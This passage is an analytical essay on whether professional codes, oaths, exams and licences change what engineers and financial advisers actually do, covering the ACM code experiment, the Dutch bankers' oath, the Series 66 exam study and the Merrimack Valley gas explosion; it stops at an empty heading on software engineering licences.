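# Do professional bodies, codes and certifications change what engineers do? The record in security, privacy and safety, and what it predicts for AI safety work

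## What is a professional norm, and how does it reach an engineer's work?

A professional norm is a shared expectation about how members of an occupation should do their work. Some norms are unwritten, such as a software team's habit of having a colleague read every change before release. Others are written down. Professional bodies, the membership organisations of an occupation, write codes of conduct and often examine their members. Standards bodies, such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), write technical and management standards that firms can choose to adopt. Governments turn some of these rules into law.

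Codes and certifications are meant to change what engineers do in their daily work. Researchers have measured how far they do so in security, privacy and safety, and people who want codes and certifications for AI work now face the same question. The researchers' results are hard to interpret without knowing what each kind of document is and who backs it.

### The instruments

Firms in British construction often use "accreditation" and "certification" interchangeably, according to FM Business Daily's *Accreditation vs certification* (2026), although the words describe different kinds of assurance. The quickest way to tell such instruments apart is to ask who issues each one and who can withdraw it.

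A code of ethics is a professional body's written statement of how its members should behave. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a society of computing researchers and practitioners, publishes one and expects every member to follow it. Under the procedure in force in 2022, a complainant normally had 180 days to report a breach, and the chair of the ethics committee decided whether to pursue it. Penalties ran from a letter of admonishment to expulsion. A contested case could go to the ACM Council, where three-quarters of the members had to agree on any sanction.

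ACM used this power in June 2021, when its Council unanimously revoked the membership of a computer engineering professor and barred him from ACM's journals and proceedings until 2036, according to *Upholding ACM's Principles* in Communications of the ACM. He had corrupted the peer review of conference papers, in one case by having his student draft comments that the reviewers then posted as their own. This was research misconduct, some of it at conferences that ACM runs. ACM has much less power over an engineer who ships unsafe software for an employer, because nobody needs to belong to ACM to write software.

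A technical standard sets out requirements for a product or a way of working. IEEE 754, for example, specifies how computers store and round numbers with fractional parts. IEEE, which is both a professional body for engineers and a standards body, publishes the standard and can revise or withdraw it, but cannot stop a particular firm from following it. In *Going pro?*, Groves, Winecoff and Bogen (2025) distinguish technical standards like this from process-oriented ones, which describe how people should carry out the work. ISO 9001, the best-known standard for managing quality, is process-oriented.

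An organisation can be certified only to a standard with requirements that an outsider can audit. A certification body examines a firm's management system and, if satisfied, issues a certificate that the firm conforms to a standard such as ISO 9001. Firms cannot be certified to ISO 26000, on social responsibility, because it contains only guidance, as ANSI's *It's crystal clear. No certification to ISO 26000 guidance standard* (2010) explains. ISO writes the standards, but commercial certifiers such as the Norwegian company DNV issue the certificates and can withdraw those they have issued. A firm can also follow a standard without paying for an audit, though it then cannot advertise this to customers, as DNV's *ISO accreditation vs ISO certification* explains. The number of certificates may therefore be higher or lower than the number of firms that follow the standard.

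Certifiers need supervision too. Accreditation is official recognition that a certifier or auditor is competent to issue certificates. In Britain the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS) grants it, and can suspend, reduce or withdraw it when a certifier fails to meet the requirements, according to UKAS's *Suspending, withdrawing or reducing accreditation*. After suspending the BBA, a certifier in the building trade, UKAS reported nearly 3,000 accreditations and fewer than 20 bodies under an imposed suspension, in a statement published by the roofing trade body NFRC (2026). This could mean that certifiers do their job well, or that UKAS seldom catches the ones who don't. UKAS also tells clients that existing certificates stand after a suspension unless the certifier issued them wrongly. In most countries a certifier can operate without accreditation, according to *What is certification*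 from IAF, the former international association of accreditation bodies. Two firms certified to ISO 9001 may therefore have passed quite different tests.

Personal certification applies to an individual. ISC2, a membership body for security workers, awards the CISSP (Certified Information Systems Security Professional) to people who pass its exam and meet its experience requirement. Holders must commit to its code of ethics, and under ISC2 rules a peer review panel can act against a knowing violation, up to revoking the certificate. In February 2026 ISC2 also published a *Code of Professional Conduct* for the entire security profession, developed with nearly 1,400 volunteers (ISC2, 2026). This code is presented as a guide and includes no penalty for a breach. ISC2 could hardly enforce one across the profession, because it has no authority over people outside its more than 265,000 certified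 members and associates.

A licence is legal permission to do work or use a title that is otherwise forbidden. The Texas Board of Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors, for example, issues the state's Professional Engineer licence and can suspend or revoke it. An engineer who loses the licence may no longer offer engineering services to the public in Texas, whereas a security analyst who loses a CISSP certification may lose a job that requires it but can still work elsewhere.

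### Why organisations adopt the same norms

Most engineers meet these instruments through an employer, so it matters why employers adopt them. *The Iron Cage Revisited*, a 1983 article by the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell, describes three ways that organisations in the same field come to resemble each other. The first is coercion, by the law or by a funder or buyer the organisation depends on. The second is imitation, when managers who don't know what works copy others who seem to know. The third is normative and works through professions. People who trained in similar schools and belong to the same associations carry their idea of proper practice from one employer to another.

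*Unlocking the “Iron Cage” of Corporate Conformity* (Harrison, 2024) retells one of the cases behind the theory. New York's public television station, WNET, depended on government money that the Reagan administration had cut, and was under pressure not to upset its critics in Washington. Consultants then advised the station, which was made up of small, autonomous departments, to reorganise from the top down, and it came to look like any other broadcaster. Several pressures worked at once, as they do with most standards. A ministry that buys only from certified suppliers is coercing them, and a start-up that copies a competitor's list of certificates is imitating. An engineer who learned in one job to review designs for security flaws, and keeps doing so in the next, brings the norm to the new job.

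Beckert (2010), in *Institutional Isomorphism Revisited*, argues that DiMaggio and Powell meant only to explain convergence where it occurs, not to claim that organisations converge more than they diverge, and that their article's influence has left a one-sided picture. A larger gap for the present question is that the three routes explain why firms end up with the same policies and certificates, but not whether anyone in those firms works differently.

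### Decoupling

Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, distinguish an organisation's formal structure, meaning its departments, rules and programmes, from its daily work. Outsiders judge an organisation largely by its structure. One with the expected departments and procedures looks responsible, attracts money, and can defend itself when something goes wrong, whether or not the procedures help. But the rules are general, and following them to the letter often gets in the way of particular tasks. The convenient solution is decoupling, which means adopting a standard on paper while daily work stays as it was.

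Their example from safety is the No Smoking sign, which an organisation needs to escape a charge of negligence, whether or not anyone enforces it. They also expect organisations that depend on this kind of legitimacy to keep inspection to a minimum, because a real inspection would expose the gap between rules and practice. They list professionalism as one way to avoid inspection. Managers hand the work to professionals, assume they act in good faith, and stop checking. On this account, hiring certified people can be a way of avoiding scrutiny.

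Meyer and Rowan proposed a theory and measured none of this, and their claims are more cautious than the paper's reputation suggests. They took no position on whether decoupled organisations do worse overall, and thought that public commitment to a rule might bind staff to make things work behind the scenes. They expected the problem more in organisations such as schools, whose output is hard to judge, than in carmakers, whose products customers and governments can inspect. Software security and privacy look more like the school, because a buyer cannot see a missing safeguard and an attacker may not find it for years.

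### The chain from text to outcome

Decoupling is one of several ways a norm can fail. For a published norm to do any good, the engineer has to know about it, have the skill, time and authority to follow it, and then follow it. Following it must also improve the outcome, which is not guaranteed, because a standard can be obsolete or wrong. Different kinds of study examine different steps.

| Link | What has to hold | How researchers measure it |
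|---|---|---|
| Text | A body has published the norm, and firms have adopted it | Comparisons of documents, counts of codes and certificates |
| Knowledge | The engineer knows what the norm asks | Surveys, recall questions, exam results |
| Means | The engineer has the skill, time and authority | Laboratory tasks, interviews about deadlines and who decides |
| Conduct | The engineer does what the norm asks | Inspection of code and records, observation at work |
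| Outcome | Harm falls as a result | Rates of injury, breach or accident |

Losses along the chain multiply. In an invented example, 60 of a firm's 100 engineers have heard of a new secure-coding rule, 30 of those have the time and authority to apply it, and 15 of those do. If all 100 began with the same number of security flaws and the rule halves the number left by each engineer who follows it, the firm's total falls by 7.5 per cent. A researcher who counted flaws across the whole firm might well detect no change, and could conclude that the rule was useless when 85 engineers weren't using it.

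Evidence about one link therefore reveals little about the next. In a popular study design, researchers describe a dilemma and ask engineers what they would do. The answers reflect knowledge and good intentions, but they are weak evidence about conduct because the engineers answer without a deadline or a manager who wants the product released. An outcome study covers the whole chain at once, so when it finds no effect, it cannot show which link failed.

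The instruments also act on different links. An exam tests knowledge and perhaps skill, but passing it doesn't give an engineer more time or the right to stop a release. Under the new ISC2 code, security workers should communicate risks clearly, escalate concerns and document decisions, which is sensible advice for people whose managers can overrule them. A licence can give engineers more authority where the law requires a licensed engineer's signature, because they can refuse to sign. An organisational certificate acts on the employer, who controls time and authority, but auditors visit only at intervals and see mostly what the firm has prepared.

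### Selection and treatment

Outcome studies can also mislead because firms choose whether to seek a certificate, and those that do may already differ from those that don't. The selection effect is the difference that exists because better (or worse) performers choose certification. The treatment effect is the change that certification causes.

In this example, with invented figures, one group of factories obtains a safety certificate and another does not. A researcher has each group's injuries per 100 workers for the year before certification and the year after.

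| Injuries per 100 workers (invented) | Before | After | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certified factories | 3.3 | 3.0 | 0.3 |
| Uncertified factories | 4.1 | 4.0 | 0.1 |
| Gap between the groups | 0.8 | 1.0 | |

Someone who sees only the later year will report that certified factories have 1.0 fewer injuries per 100 workers, a quarter less than the others. But 0.8 of that gap was there before anybody had a certificate. Looking only at the certified factories gives a fall of 0.3, which is still too generous, because injuries fell by 0.1 in the uncertified ones too and something other than the certificate must have caused that. The difference-in-differences method subtracts one fall from the other:

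(3.3 − 3.0) − (4.1 − 4.0) = 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2

By this reasoning, the certified factories would have ended at 3.2 without the certificate. They ended at 3.0, about 6 per cent better.

The estimate assumes that without certification both groups would have changed by the same amount. Researchers call this assumption parallel trends, and they can never observe it directly. If a new manager had already been cutting injuries by 0.3 a year and applied for the certificate along the way, the true effect would be zero. A bad year can also mislead. A factory might have an unusual run of accidents, seek certification in response, and then return to its normal rate, as it would have done anyway. Comparing several earlier years helps to expose both problems. It doesn't account for changes in how carefully a factory records its injuries, which certification may well cause.

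A buyer who just wants a safer supplier can use the whole gap of 1.0, because it doesn't matter to the buyer why certified factories are safer. A legislator who is thinking of making the certificate compulsory can hope for 0.2 at most from this evidence, and perhaps less, because the law would bring in the factories that had chosen not to certify, and they have the most reason to comply only on paper.

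## Does a code of ethics change what software developers decide?

In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) avoided the selection effect by choosing at random who received the ACM code. ACM had just revised the code for the first time since 1992 and describes it as a basis for ethical decision making. The researchers knew of no earlier test of that claim.

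### The experiment

The team first asked software engineering researchers about ethical decisions they had faced. People struggled to recall any or were uncomfortable discussing their own, so the team used posts from Software Engineering Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site for programmers. The team sorted 82 posts tagged "ethics" into six themes, including user data, code quality and honesty to customers, and turned them into vignettes (short descriptions of a situation with two possible actions). Other vignettes came from a 1998 study of business students by Cleek and Leonard, whose design the team was adapting. Nine graduate students tested the 21 candidates. The team kept 11, favoring those the students had disagreed on, because people make the obvious choice in an easy dilemma even without a code.

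The participants were 63 students on a third-year software engineering course and 105 professional developers in the US with at least five years' experience. Each imagined starting work as lead developer at a fictional company. The researchers told a randomly chosen group (29 students and 49 professionals) that the company's culture was based on the ACM code, showed them a short version and linked to the full text. They told the others (34 students and 56 professionals) that the culture was based on strong ethical standards, and showed them no code. Everyone then read the vignettes in random order and, for each, chose one of the two actions or answered that they were unsure.

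One vignette resembled the dispute between Waymo and Uber, in which an engineer took self-driving car code home before leaving Waymo for its competitor. Participants could download data to a personal hard drive and keep working at home, or stay later at work.

| Waymo vignette | Take the data home | Unsure | Stay at work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, ACM code | 0 | 2 | 27 |
| Students, control | 1 | 1 | 32 |
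| Professionals, ACM code | 5 | 3 | 41 |
| Professionals, control | 6 | 3 | 47 |

About 84 per cent of the professionals chose to stay at work, with or without the code. The researchers compared the two groups on each vignette with a Kruskal-Wallis test, which ranks all the answers and checks whether one group tends to rank higher. Because running eleven tests makes a chance difference more likely, they also applied a Benjamini-Hochberg correction, which requires stronger evidence when there are many tests. They found no significant difference on any vignette, among students or professionals. They could also check which students had opened the full code or spent at least thirty seconds on the page about the company. Excluding the two in the code group who had done neither did not change the results.

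### What the experiment could have missed

Murphy-Hill said in a 2018 NC State statement that the team was "unable to find any effect". Later writers have been less careful. *[Extended] Ethics in Computer Security Research* (2025), for example, cites the experiment as a finding that codes do not significantly affect professionals' decisions. That is a stronger claim, because a study of this size could miss a real effect.

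Suppose that half of developers would choose the ethical action without a code. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5 per cent threshold, a study needs the true difference to be about 2.8 standard errors. With 49 and 56 professionals, that comes to

2.8 × √(0.25/49 + 0.25/56) ≈ 0.27

or 27 percentage points. The code would have had to move professionals from 50 to 77 per cent. For the students, the figure is 35 points. Correcting for eleven tests makes this worse, and if the code affected only one vignette, the professionals would have needed a difference of about 36 points. An effect of 10 points would be a good return on a page of text, but the study had only about a one in six chance of detecting it on any given vignette, even before the correction. Detecting it reliably would take about 390 people in each group.

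Some of the counts do differ. On the other intellectual property vignette, 35 of the 49 professionals who saw the code (71 per cent) chose the first action, against 28 of the 56 who didn't (50 per cent). Chance would produce a gap at least this large only about 2 per cent of the time, which passes the 5 per cent threshold for a single test. But across eleven vignettes, chance would produce at least one such gap more than a fifth of the time, and the students showed nothing similar. The vignette on collecting user data is harder to dismiss, because people who saw the code chose the second action more often in both samples, by 16 percentage points among students and 13 among professionals. A sample of 168 people is too small to tell whether that is a real effect or luck.

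The researchers also lost some statistical power by testing each vignette separately. They would have missed a small effect in the same direction on all eleven. Scoring each participant across the whole set would have been a more sensitive test.

The control group also heard that their company had strong ethical standards, so the experiment measured what the ACM code adds to a general ethical message. Both messages could have helped equally. In ordinary work, developers have to know about the code before it can affect their decisions, and only 39 of the 105 professionals knew beforehand that ACM had one.

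Finally, as McNamara and colleagues acknowledge, questionnaire answers may not match what people do. People may describe themselves as better than they are, especially just after reading a code. But that should have made the code look effective, so in this respect the null result is slightly more informative than it seems. A bigger problem, as with any study of this kind, is that participants answered without pressure from a release date or a manager.

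### The Volkswagen vignette

Another vignette resembled the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which software in diesel cars kept pollution within legal limits only when it detected an official test. Among the professionals, 21 of the 49 who saw the code of ethics chose to write such software, as did 21 of the 56 who didn't see it. Among the students, 12 of 63 did.

After the questionnaire, participants could say whether they had recognised any news stories. None of the 19 students who mentioned Volkswagen had chosen to write the cheating software, compared with 12 of the other 44, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.013). Only one professional mentioned the scandal, so the researchers couldn't make the same comparison for professionals. McNamara and colleagues suggest that showing developers how their decisions resemble notorious cases might work where a code doesn't. A review by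 Anandayuvaraj (2022) took up the idea but noted that the sample was small.

This result is weak evidence for teaching ethics through cases. The researchers randomised who saw the code but not who knew about Volkswagen, and students who follow the news may be more careful in other ways. They also asked about news stories only after the students had made their decisions, when a student who had just agreed to cheat had a reason not to mention the scandal.

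Even if knowing the story caused the better answers, the students may only have recognised a question they already knew the answer to. Teaching a case is useful if it helps students with dilemmas that look different, and a vignette copied from the case cannot test that. It would be easy to test by teaching the story to a random half of a class, then asking everyone about an unrelated product.

In the real scandal, software engineers raised objections with management but did not take their concerns to the authorities. They seem to have known that the device was wrong, but they lacked either the power to stop it or the willingness to go outside the company. A code or a case study would not obviously give them either.

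### Having a code and enforcing it

Researchers had long disagreed about the effects of company codes before the ACM experiment. McNamara and colleagues list six earlier studies that found fewer unethical decisions where a code was present, and two, including Cleek and Leonard's, that found no significant effect. Few earlier studies looked at computing. One that did, by Harrington in 1996, found that codes did little to stop information systems employees from misusing computers.

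Schell-Busey (2009), in *The Deterrent Effects of Ethics Codes for Corporate Crime*, combined 36 studies published before 2004, most of which compared people or companies with a code to those without one. People with a code scored 0.19 standard deviations higher on ethical judgements, 0.28 higher on intentions and 0.20 higher on behaviour. If half of people would otherwise choose the ethical action, an increase of 0.2 standard deviations would raise that share to about 59 per cent. The ACM experiment would usually have missed an effect of that size, so its null result is compatible with her small positive one.

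Schell-Busey's estimate has problems, though. In 73 per cent of the studies, researchers did not assign codes at random, so the results may partly reflect more careful hiring or stricter managers at firms that write codes. Nearly 87 per cent relied on people's reports about themselves or their firms. She also left out studies of professional codes, so her average covers only rules that employers issue to their own staff.

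*Bad Apples, Bad Cases, and Bad Barrels* (Kish-Gephart, Harrison and Treviño, 2010), a larger meta-analysis of unethical decisions at work, separated having a code from enforcing one. After controlling for other influences, it found that having a code made no detectable difference to unethical choices, while enforcement was associated with fewer of them. This may explain part of Schell-Busey's result. If firms with codes also tend to have managers who act on them, some of the difference between firms with and without codes will be due to the managers rather than the code. The two findings also fit Meyer and Rowan's account of decoupling.

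The evidence on enforcement is thinner than the conclusion suggests. Schell-Busey found a positive effect when she pooled the results, but of the seven studies of individual decisions she reviewed, three found that enforcement mattered, three found that it didn't and one was mixed. *Good apples in good barrels*, a 2020 follow-up, notes that the meta-analytic finding rests on a limited number of studies. It found that strongly enforced codes reduced unethical behaviour only among more conscientious people, so enforcement may not restrain the people most likely to cause trouble.

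Kish-Gephart and her colleagues also found, unexpectedly, that several of the influences they studied predicted unethical behaviour better than they predicted unethical intentions. So a vignette study that finds no effect on what people say they would do doesn't rule out an effect on what they do.

The distinction between having a code and enforcing it puts professional bodies at a disadvantage in software. An employer can discipline a developer who breaks the company's code, but ACM has no power over the many developers who never joined. The experiment couldn't test the effect of enforcement, because participants faced no consequences for choosing the worse action.

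### The Dutch bankers' oath

The Netherlands has tried a stronger version of a code, an integrity oath for bankers. Senior bankers have had to swear one since 2013, and since January 2015 the law has required one from every employee in the banking sector. They promise, among other things, to put the customer's interests at the centre when weighing them against those of shareholders and the bank. Employees are personally accountable for keeping the oath, and an independent foundation enforces it. DutchNews' *Bankers must uphold oath of integrity, says finance minister* (2016) reports that Dutch researchers found two thirds of those who swore the oath did not feel bound by it. The minister responded by warning that people who broke it could face disciplinary proceedings.

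Weitzel and Kirchler (2022), in *The Banker's Oath And Financial Advice*, measured conduct directly. Between August 2019 and March 2020, 51 trained auditors posing as customers visited 201 branches of two large Dutch banks. Each said they wanted an €8,000 loan for a car and had €12,000 in savings with no plans for the money. A public budgeting calculator recommended that such a customer keep €3,800 in reserve, which left €8,200, enough to buy the car. A loan would earn the bank fees and interest that the customer did not need to pay. After the visit, the auditor rated how strongly the adviser had recommended borrowing and how strongly the adviser had recommended using savings.

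The researchers randomly assigned the advisers to three groups of 67. In the control group, 46.3 per cent favoured the loan. When the auditor began by mentioning the oath and asking what it was for, 29.9 per cent did. When the auditor instead complained that their own bank cared more about profits than clients, and asked how the adviser's bank protected its customers, 35.8 per cent favoured the loan, which was not significantly different from the control group.

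This study is the best evidence here that a pledge can affect conduct, because the advisers didn't know that anyone was studying them. But every adviser had already sworn the oath, so the study tested the effect of a reminder, not the effect of swearing it. Nearly half of the advisers who got no reminder steered the customer towards an unnecessary loan, more than four years after the oath became compulsory for all staff. That share might have been the same or higher without the oath.

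Weitzel and Kirchler's numbers are too small to support their suggestion that mentioning the oath does more than draw attention to customers' interests. They base it on the indirect question having no significant effect, but the results for the two reminders differ by only 6 points, or four advisers out of 67. A customer who asks about the oath may also seem harder to fool. In an earlier audit study they cite, customers who appeared financially sophisticated got better advice.

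The timing of an oath may matter more than the promise itself. IESE Business School's *Honesty oaths can help companies curb dishonest behavior* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers led by Janis Zickfeld tested 21 honesty oaths on about 21,500 people in the US and UK, who played a game with real money at stake. The oath came with the task, as the auditor's question did in the Dutch banks, whereas bankers normally swear theirs once, at a ceremony. Timing doesn't fully explain the ACM result, because McNamara and colleagues also showed people the code just before they decided. But the experiment suggests that having people sign a code of conduct once a year is a poor way to use it. Training may not be an adequate substitute either. In a 2018 audit study with a similar loan scenario, Harms found that an ethics programme at a Dutch bank had no effect on the advice customers received.

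### Since the ACM experiment

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a replication of the ACM experiment with developers or AI practitioners. Recent studies have mostly used interviews and surveys, which are better at showing what makes a norm hard to follow than at measuring its effect. *Beyond the principle-practice gap* (2026) draws on interviews about responsible AI practice in one small, specialised field. *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (2025) draws on interviews and a survey about how product managers make ethical decisions on generative AI.

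*Who Speaks for Ethics?* (2025), a survey of 217 software practitioners, is more useful on time and authority because it covers pressures that a vignette leaves out. Of the 22 respondents whose priority was meeting release deadlines, 14 said that this interfered with ethical considerations, as did 14 of the 25 whose priority was satisfying investors. Both groups reported significantly more interference than people who put quality first. The groups are small, and the answers are the respondents' own impressions.

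Codes sometimes fail to affect decisions for reasons other than pressure. *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* (2026), a study of computer science students' job searches, cites earlier research in which few students on a computing ethics course used the ethical theories they had learned when they reasoned about decisions. It also cites work by Widder and Nafus, who found that software engineers regarded the ethical consequences of AI components as too far removed from their own work. Many of the largest questions never reach developers. An article summarised by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute makes this point about whether a company should build a given tool at all, which it treats as a matter of business ethics.

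A better test would be to give a code to randomly chosen development teams and then compare what they built with what other teams built. This is harder in software than in finance, where researchers can look up advisers' misconduct records and check, for example, whether a change to a licensing exam affected them.

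## Do exams and licences change conduct?

American investment advisers usually have to pass an exam before they can sell advice, and a public database lists their misconduct. In 2010 the regulators who write one of these exams reduced the share covering rules and ethics. Kowaleski, Sutherland and Vetter (2020), in *Can ethics be taught*, compared advisers who worked for the same employer in the same place and year but had passed different versions. Those who had passed the older version were a quarter less likely to commit misconduct.

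### The Series 66 exam

NASAA, an association of state securities regulators, designs the exam, called the Series 66. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), an industry-funded body that makes and enforces rules for its members under government supervision, administers it. People who pass have worked in the industry for five years on average, mostly carrying out trades for customers (Sutherland, 2020, *Study finds ethics can be taught—in finance, at least*).

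The rules questions cover topics such as how a firm may pay its advisers and when an adviser may take possession of a client's money. The ethics questions cover fiduciary duty, the obligation to act in the client's interest rather than one's own. Until the end of 2009, rules and ethics together made up 80 per cent of the exam and technical material 20 per cent. From January 2010, the split was 50–50. NASAA's *Series 66 Exam Specification* (2011) lists technical topics such as debt-to-equity ratios and internal rates of return. The change is useful to researchers because the regulators were responding to calls for more technical training and not, as far as Sutherland describes it, to a change in advisers' behaviour.

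The change was also large for candidates. *Yes, ethics can be taught* (Beasley, 2019) cites a guide that recommends 75 to 100 hours of preparation. If candidates study each topic in proportion to its share of the exam questions, the new version removed 22 to 30 hours of study on rules and ethics. By comparison, the developers in the ACM code experiment had a short text to read just before answering.

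The researchers had records of nearly 1.2 million people who worked at US securities firms between 2007 and 2017. *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2016) found that 0.60 per cent of all registered brokers and advisers received a new misconduct record in a given year. At that rate, a firm with 1,000 advisers would have six offenders a year if they had all passed the newer exam, and a quarter fewer, four or five, if they had all passed the older one. The true numbers for people who took the Series 66 are probably somewhat higher, because Egan and colleagues found more misconduct among people qualified to give investment advice.

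Holders of the Series 66 or the related Series 65 were about 50 per cent more likely than the average adviser to receive a misconduct record. They do different work and may have more opportunity to mislead a client, so this comparison does not show that the exam makes people dishonest. Kowaleski and colleagues avoided the problem by comparing holders with other holders.

### Did the two groups differ anyway?

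Everyone who passed before 2010 took the older exam and everyone after that took the newer one, so any other difference between the two generations could explain the result.

The most obvious difference between the two groups is experience. Kowaleski and colleagues controlled for it, and any remaining error should work against their finding, because Egan and colleagues found slightly less misconduct among people new to the industry. The financial crisis should also have made the older group look worse, because recorded misconduct rose in its aftermath and the advisers whose clients had lost money in 2008 had all qualified before the exam changed.

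Another possibility is that the worst members of the older group had already left. Suppose its members had been advisers for five years, so that about 3 per cent had offended. Egan and colleagues found that 27 per cent of offenders leave the industry within a year, against 9 per cent of advisers generally, so misconduct would have removed about an extra 0.5 per cent of the group. Even if all of these people had stayed and reoffended at 11 per cent a year, the rate Egan and colleagues found in the first year after an offence, the group's misconduct rate would have been only about 0.06 percentage points higher, which is less than half of the roughly 0.15-point gap between the two exams.

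It is harder to rule out that an exam with more finance in it attracted a different kind of person. Ethics Unwrapped's *Can ethics be taught*, a summary from the University of Texas, describes controls for gender, upbringing and early career experience. The pattern of results also helps to address this, because the exam mattered most for inexperienced advisers with clean records and had little or no effect on those who had already committed misconduct. If the newer exam had merely let in more known offenders, the gap would have disappeared among people with clean records. The researchers concluded that selection into the qualification could not fully explain the result. I think that is right as far as it goes, but candidates with clean records could still have differed in ways that no database captures.

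RIA Compliance Consultants' *Recent Changes Regarding the Series 65 and Series 66 Examinations* (2010) reports that the pass mark for the Series 65 also rose, from 68.5 to 72 per cent, on the day the exams changed. If the Series 66 became harder to pass too, the newer group was selected more strictly, which would not obviously make its members behave worse.

### Rules, ethics and theft

Advisers who studied the rules for longer may simply have known them better. To test this, the researchers looked at 18,754 incidents of theft, fraud and deceit, which everybody knows to be wrong. The advisers who had passed the older exam committed fewer of these as well. This result also counts against another explanation, that the extra technical training led advisers to sell more complicated products and so attract more complaints, because technical training doesn't obviously lead anyone to commit theft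 or fraud.

The measure misses misconduct that no customer, employer or regulator noticed. The study also does not measure the benefits of the technical material. Sutherland acknowledges that advisers who passed the newer exam may have given better recommendations.

According to Walsh's *Can ethics be taught* (MIT Sloan, 2019), the exam made less difference at firms where misconduct was common. Advisers who had passed the older exam were also more likely to leave such firms. They were the most likely to leave after the news broke in 2016 that Wells Fargo staff had opened millions of fake accounts. Some left before a scandal became public, and Walsh gives the difference as 6.5 per cent for firms with major scandals ahead. If that means 6.5 per cent more than the 19 in 100 advisers who leave a firm in an ordinary year, it is about one extra departure per 100 advisers.

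These departures are good for the advisers, and regulators may see them as a sign of trouble. It is less clear that they help customers, since a firm that loses its more scrupulous staff may get worse. An adviser with a portable qualification finds it easier to resign than to stop a manager from pushing bad products.

Training supervisors may do more. *Supervisor Informal Authority and Employee Financial Misconduct* (Kowaleski, Sutherland and Vetter, 2020) compared branches of the same firm in the same year and found less misconduct where the supervisor had passed the older exam. Adding the supervisor's identity to a statistical model of branch misconduct raised the variation it explained by 16 per cent, while adding the firm's identity raised it by 7 per cent. Under the paper's most cautious assumptions, supervisors and firms mattered about equally.

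### What surrounds the exam

Advisers took both versions of the Series 66 under the same system of registration and discipline, so the study cannot show what effect the exam would have without that system. Brokers must register with FINRA to work, and they must disclose customer complaints, regulatory actions, criminal proceedings and dismissals, which FINRA publishes in its BrokerCheck database. FINRA can also suspend people or bar them from the industry, so advisers who learn the rules also learn that breaking them can end their careers.

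The system is less strict in practice than it sounds. Egan and colleagues followed every registered adviser from 2005 to 2015. Their figures show the following outcomes for the next year.

| Per 100 advisers | After misconduct | No misconduct that year |
|---|---|---|
| Stay at the same firm | 52 | 81 |
| Move to another firm in the industry | 21 | 10 |
| Leave the industry | 27 | 9 |

Employers punish misconduct fairly heavily, and 48 per cent of offenders leave their firm, compared with 19 per cent of other advisers. But 44 per cent of the offenders who leave find another job in the industry within a year, not far below the 52 per cent for advisers who leave with no misconduct that year. Nearly three-quarters of offenders are therefore still in the industry a year later. Those who change firms tend to move to ones that pay less and already employ more people with misconduct records.

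FINRA itself removes relatively few people. In 2015 it suspended or barred about 700, when roughly 644,000 were registered. If 0.60 per cent of those registered received a new misconduct record each year, that would be nearly 3,900 people, more than five times the number FINRA suspended or barred. Some of their offences would not have justified a suspension, but the comparison suggests that most of the discipline comes from employers.

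About 27 per cent of the advisers with a misconduct record had more than one offence, compared with the 2 per cent or so expected if offences were random. Customers could avoid much of this misconduct by looking up an adviser's record, but many don't know that the records exist or how to read them. Misconduct was more common at firms serving ordinary households and in counties with more elderly and less educated residents.

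SIFMA, the securities industry's trade association, disputed this account in *Flawed Report Overstates Advisor Misconduct*. It argued that the study does not explain how regulators review disclosures and pursue offenders, and gives the system too little credit. The study's definition of misconduct is also debatable, because it includes customer disputes that a firm settled, perhaps to avoid the cost of fighting them. But Egan and colleagues got similar results when they counted only clear cases of dishonesty, such as fraud and unauthorised trading.

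A public record and the power to bar people do not stop employers from hiring known offenders, which matters for proposals to create a FINRA for AI. The exam study is more encouraging, but everyone in it needed the licence, so it compares amounts of ethics training and does not test licensing itself.

### Licensing in other occupations

Economists have studied licensing in many occupations, usually by comparing places with stricter and looser rules. A White House review in 2015 concluded that most of this research had found no improvement in quality or safety, although licensing often raised prices. For example, Morris Kleiner and Robert Kudrle examined the teeth of new Air Force recruits and found that those from states with stricter dental licensing did not have healthier teeth. Patients in those states did pay more.

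Midwifery is an exception. Mark Anderson and colleagues found that maternal deaths fell in the parts of the US that began to license midwives in the early twentieth century. Many midwives then had little training, so even a basic requirement could make a difference. Stricter rules for dentists had less effect because dentists had all been to dental school. On this reading, a licence helps most when it requires something that practitioners lack and that matters to the outcome. That would also fit the Series 66 result.

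### The Professional Engineer licence

Where the law requires a licensed engineer's seal on a plan, a Professional Engineer can refuse to give it, a power that investment advisers lack. Engineers are also personally responsible for the plans they seal, which gives them a strong reason to refuse bad ones.

Most American engineers never need this licence. Many states have an industrial exemption, a law that lets companies use unlicensed engineers for some or all of their own work. The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) wants states to license everyone in charge of engineering that could affect public safety.

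The exemption drew national attention after an accident in Massachusetts on 13 September 2018, when high-pressure gas entered the low-pressure pipes that served homes in the Merrimack Valley. The explosions and fires damaged 131 structures, according to *Natural Gas Distribution System Project Development and Review* (2018), a report by the federal National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). ENR's *NTSB Issues Urgent Recommendations After Mass. Pipeline Explosions* reports that one person died and at least 21 went to hospital.

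The utility, Columbia Gas, was replacing an old main. Regulators, the valves that control pressure, measured it through sensing lines attached to the old pipe, and the work plans did not mention moving those lines. When workers cut off the old pipe, its pressure fell, and the regulators opened further, as if the whole system were short of gas.

WGBH's *Transportation Safety Board Says Columbia Gas Could Have Prevented Merrimack Valley Fires* (2018) reports that a field engineer without a licence had prepared the plans. Neither the state nor the company required a licensed engineer to prepare or review them. According to the safety magazine ISHN, the NTSB thought that a review by all the relevant departments, together with a licensed engineer's seal, would probably have caught the omission. The agency urged Massachusetts to end its exemption for this work, and the state did so. CBS News' *NTSB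 Recommends Stronger Gas Regulations After Merrimack Valley Explosions* quotes the complaint that states with such exemptions let people design gas systems without a licence, while every state requires one to cut hair. The NTSB's final report in 2019 extended the recommendation to the 34 states that exempted gas projects, up from the 31 that officials had first counted.

This is a plausible judgement by experienced investigators, but it comes from one accident. They recommended two remedies, and the departmental review alone might have been enough. A licensed engineer who didn't know where the sensing lines ran could have sealed the same plans. NCEES, the council of state licensing boards, supported the recommendations, but it and NSPE have an interest in wider licensing. A better test would be to compare gas accidents before and after states dropped the exemption, with other states as a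 control.

### The software engineering licence

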